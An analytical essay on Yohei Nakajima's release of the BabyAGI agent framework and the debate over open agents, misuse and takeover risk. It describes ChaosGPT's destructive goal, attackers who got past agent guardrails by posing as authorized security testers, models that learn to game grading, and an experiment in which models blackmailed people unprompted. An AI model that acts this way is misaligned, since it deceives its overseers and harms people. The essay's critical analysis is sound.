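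Nakajima meant BabyAGI as a simple framework that other people could start from. JJ of OSS Capital, an investor who specializes in open-source companies, persuaded him to release it. Nakajima didn't mention safety when he explained to Cognitive Revolution in October 2023 why he had published the program.

When asked whether startups should build in public, Nakajima called open source "a good marketing technique". He thought it suited a founder with no connections who wants to sell tools to developers, because contributors become a network and a popular project impresses buyers. He saw little reason for a strong technical team that already knows large customers to open-source its work.

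In 2020 Nakajima tweeted about building software without writing code, and founders and other investors started bringing him deals in that field. The same happened when he launched a collection of NFTs, or digital collectibles. After BabyAGI became popular, he considered turning it into a company but did not want to run one alongside his fund. He preferred to invest in several of the teams building on his code, which he described as the ideal opportunity for an investor.

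Nakajima's financial interest doesn't make his safety argument wrong. But by his own account, he came to that argument after hearing from critics, so it better explains why he kept publishing than why he started.

His choice of licence also fits the commercial reasons better. BabyAGI 2o carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. It excludes any warranty or liability on the author's part and sets no limits on what people do with the agent, so the README's request to be careful is only advice. The licence also doesn't require anyone to share what they build, so a company can take the code and develop a more powerful agent in private. Copyleft licences such as the GPL at least require people who distribute a modified program to offer its source code.

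### Finding out early

Nakajima compares public work with private work, but publishing code doesn't stop anyone from working in private. He told Zero Knowledge that people were connecting BabyAGI to a machine that mixes chemicals, rather like a 3D printer, to test new materials quickly. This "felt kind of dangerous" to him. He knew about the project because its developers had written to him, which is a point in favour of openness. But they didn't need his permission, and other developers could build something similar without telling him.

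Zvi Mowshowitz gave a better argument for early release in the first week of April 2023. He called the program he was discussing AutoGPT, but he must have meant Nakajima's, because he said that GPT had written its code and accompanying paper, and that its creator was thinking of making it a partner in his venture capital fund. Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, was a game developer. One of Mowshowitz's readers also quoted the passage on paperclips and squiggles from Nakajima's write-up.

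Mowshowitz remarked sarcastically that anyone creating agents with arbitrary goals should make them available to everyone, since otherwise nobody would find out what could go wrong, and then said he basically agreed. A week earlier he had lamented that people could not be kept from building agents, but now he was glad to see them trying hard because it avoided an "agent overhang". If turning a model into an agent is easy but nobody does it, the danger stays hidden until someone does it with a much stronger model. He thought it better to have the accidents while the damage is small. If a program this simple already threatened humanity's existence, he thought, an early close call would probably be the only hope.

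This is a good argument for releasing a weak agent in 2023, but it gets weaker as models improve, because the same loop around a stronger model can do more damage the first time it fails. Nakajima did not limit his version to that period, and presented building in public as safer in general.

The release of BabyAGI probably changed less than its admirers or critics supposed. By then Auto-GPT was public and LangChain offered simpler agents, so the technique would have spread anyway. This limits both the harm Nakajima can have done by publishing and how much the public can have learned from him in particular. His main contribution was to draw attention to the technique, and he told Labenz that he "definitely fueled the fire" once he saw the project spreading.

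### When one person is enough

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, also from April 2023, objected to the new agents because they limit human oversight of what an AI does. The Center, a research nonprofit, cited ChaosGPT, an agent built with Auto-GPT and told to "destroy humanity". It planned to find the most destructive weapons available, ran a few Google searches, and settled on the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, but could do nothing worse than tweet about it.

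The newsletter was worried about what would happen with a more capable model, when it would take only one person to ask for serious harm. If N people can use an agent and each has a small, independent chance q of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>.

If q is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% with a thousand users and 63% with a million. The good intentions of nearly everyone who copied BabyAGI are therefore little reassurance if a single user can do enough harm.

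The Center called this the "unilateralist's curse". Bostrom and two colleagues had coined the term for a slightly different problem, in which several well-meaning people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. The step happens if even one of them thinks it is safe, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. This fits the release of agents fairly well. Nakajima calls himself an optimist, and a more cautious developer with the same idea could not have prevented the release by staying quiet.

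ChaosGPT was also the kind of accident Mowshowitz wanted, a public failure that hurt nobody. He and the Center disagreed more about whether people would act on the warning than about the danger.

### Closed models and open weights

Releasing agent code in 2023 added less to people's ability to do harm than it seemed to, because that ability came mostly from the model. BabyAGI ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could train them to refuse dangerous requests, and it could also watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Kahn also warned in Fortune that agents could fill social media with false stories, but anyone who tried this with GPT-4 had to send every step through a company that could stop it.

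An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 showed that training a model to refuse is not enough. According to the CNN report *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), AI agents mapped 21 government systems in four days, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. The figures come from Dream, an Israeli AI firm that discovered the operation. CyberScoop reported that the attackers used two popular open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and got around the safety guardrails by presenting the work as authorized security testing.

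Experts described the campaign as the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, but Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described a hybrid operation in which hackers combined agents with conventional methods. The ministry also said that the affected bodies had "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Dream stressed that a system this effective needs careful adjustment by people, so free agent code evidently saved the attackers work without replacing their skill.

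The case gives Nakajima's argument only limited support. The two frameworks, neither of which is Nakajima's, are public, so defenders can study them. But Dream discovered the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented computers without going through its developer, and train away its refusals. When Zero Knowledge asked Nakajima about such models in July 2023, he said he had tried a few, found them too much work, and heard from others that they were close to OpenAI's but "not quite there yet".

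By late 2026, open-weight models were far more capable than anything Nakajima could have used in 2023. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. If that gap persists, a company that prevents strangers from using its public model for hacking delays such misuse by about half a year.

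BabyAGI 2o uses one of Anthropic's closed models by default, but it works with any model that can call tools and that its connecting software supports. Withholding a program like this would achieve little now, because a strong model can write a similar one on request, much as ChatGPT helped Nakajima write his. The more important decision is whether to release a model's weights. Nakajima's general argument for building in public could also cover releasing weights, but he made it about a short script, whose faults are easy to correct in the next version. Releasing weights carries a very different risk, because nobody can recall them if the model is dangerous.

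### A probability over a billion years

Nakajima gave his fullest answer on catastrophe in the Cognitive Revolution interview, released on 26 October 2023. Labenz mentioned a survey at a conference of AI engineers in which answers on p(doom) covered the whole range, and asked Nakajima for his.

Nakajima replied that asking for his p(doom) makes no sense without a time frame, though he wouldn't have a number even with one. Over a billion years, he put it at 100%, because he doesn't expect humans to be around by then. The question then is how likely AI is to be the cause, rather than a comet or a pandemic. He added that AI might prevent some of the other disasters, which would raise the chance that AI eventually ends humanity.

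He was right about the time frame and in his last point, but that point means that AI's share of the blame is a poor guide to whether AI makes people safer. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year without AI, or about 9.5% over a century.

| | Yearly risk from AI | Yearly risk from other causes | Risk over a century | AI's eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
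| No AI | 0% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Fairly safe AI | 0.05% | 0.02% | 6.8% | 71% |
| Dangerous AI | 1% | 0.02% | 64% | 98% |

AI is the most likely cause of humanity's end in both cases with AI, but people are safer than before in one and in much greater danger in the other. Decisions about AI policy depend on the risk over the coming decades, which Nakajima declined to estimate.

Labenz then asked whether the danger had gone up or down in the previous five years. Nakajima said he believed "we are on a path to a much better future", but that he was an optimist and the pessimists' voice was "just as important". In July he had been more definite about the present, saying that AI was far from being able to destroy humanity. The best argument he had heard for continuing was that AI could probably solve all the other problems that might end civilization.

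### Misuse and takeover

In October 2023, Nakajima thought the most likely disaster was people misusing technology, for instance to create a disease, perhaps with AI's help. His other remarks about danger also concern people misusing technology. When the hosts of Zero Knowledge brought up cloned voices, he suggested that phones should cryptographically sign the audio from their microphones, so that the person receiving a call could tell a human from a machine.

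He was also concerned about chatbots that people grow attached to. He told Cognitive Revolution that this attachment gives the chatbot some power over the person, and so gives its maker "the scaled ability to control what a chatbot might nudge a person to think". He had mixed feelings about AI companions for lonely old people, since they might make human company less appealing. With such chatbots, the company that runs the model could be the abuser, so its ability to monitor and block users offers no protection. Open models could even help, because a user could choose a companion that no company can quietly adjust.

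Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees the danger in the AI itself. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is closer to an outer alignment problem, because the training rewards the wrong thing, and it doesn't require a malicious user. Christiano's warning also includes the time frame that Nakajima had asked for.

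Signed audio and control over who uses a model help against misuse, but do little if an honest user gives an agent a harmless task and the agent has learned to pursue a different goal. The blackmail experiment by Lynch and colleagues is a reason to take this danger seriously, because nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety described another route to such agents, in which competition between companies favours those that replace people, deceive others and gain power, even if no developer wants that result.

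Nakajima gave his answer three years before Christiano's warning, when agents could do much less, so it would be unfair to treat it as a reply. But if Christiano is right, Nakajima's objection to powerful private work without oversight applies most strongly to the companies that train the leading models. Publishing a model's weights would not correct its goals if they were bad. Outsiders would learn more from test results and access for independent evaluators.

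### The health-research analogy

Nakajima opposed a general slowdown of AI. He told Cognitive Revolution that asking whether AI should slow down is like asking whether to stop health research because it might one day create a disease that wipes out humanity. Labenz answered that he would shut down some gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it. Nakajima accepted the distinction. He said that if a specific type of AI is dangerous, people should discuss what that type is, but that slowing all AI would be as wrong as slowing all health research.

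The analogy is partly right, because most uses of AI have nothing to do with catastrophe, and delaying them keeps people from benefiting, just as delaying a medicine does. But few proposals at the time were as broad as the one he rejected. The open letter of March 2023, for example, asked for a pause only in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

Health research is also strictly regulated. A New York Times article, quoted by the Center for AI Safety in April 2023, used the comparison for the opposite purpose, noting that drug companies must test medicines before selling them and that laboratories may not release new viruses to impress their shareholders. Regulating AI like medicine would slow much of it down.

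Dangerous AI research may be hard to separate from the rest. Gain-of-function studies are a small part of biology, and a hospital can do without them, but the training that makes an AI model better at programming also makes it better at breaking into computers. A limit on dangerous ability may therefore limit the most capable models in general. Nakajima did not say where he would draw the line, and his 2026 papers deal with controlling individual agents rather than with regulation. Mitchell and her colleagues would draw it at fully autonomous agents, which would rule out BabyAGI 2o.
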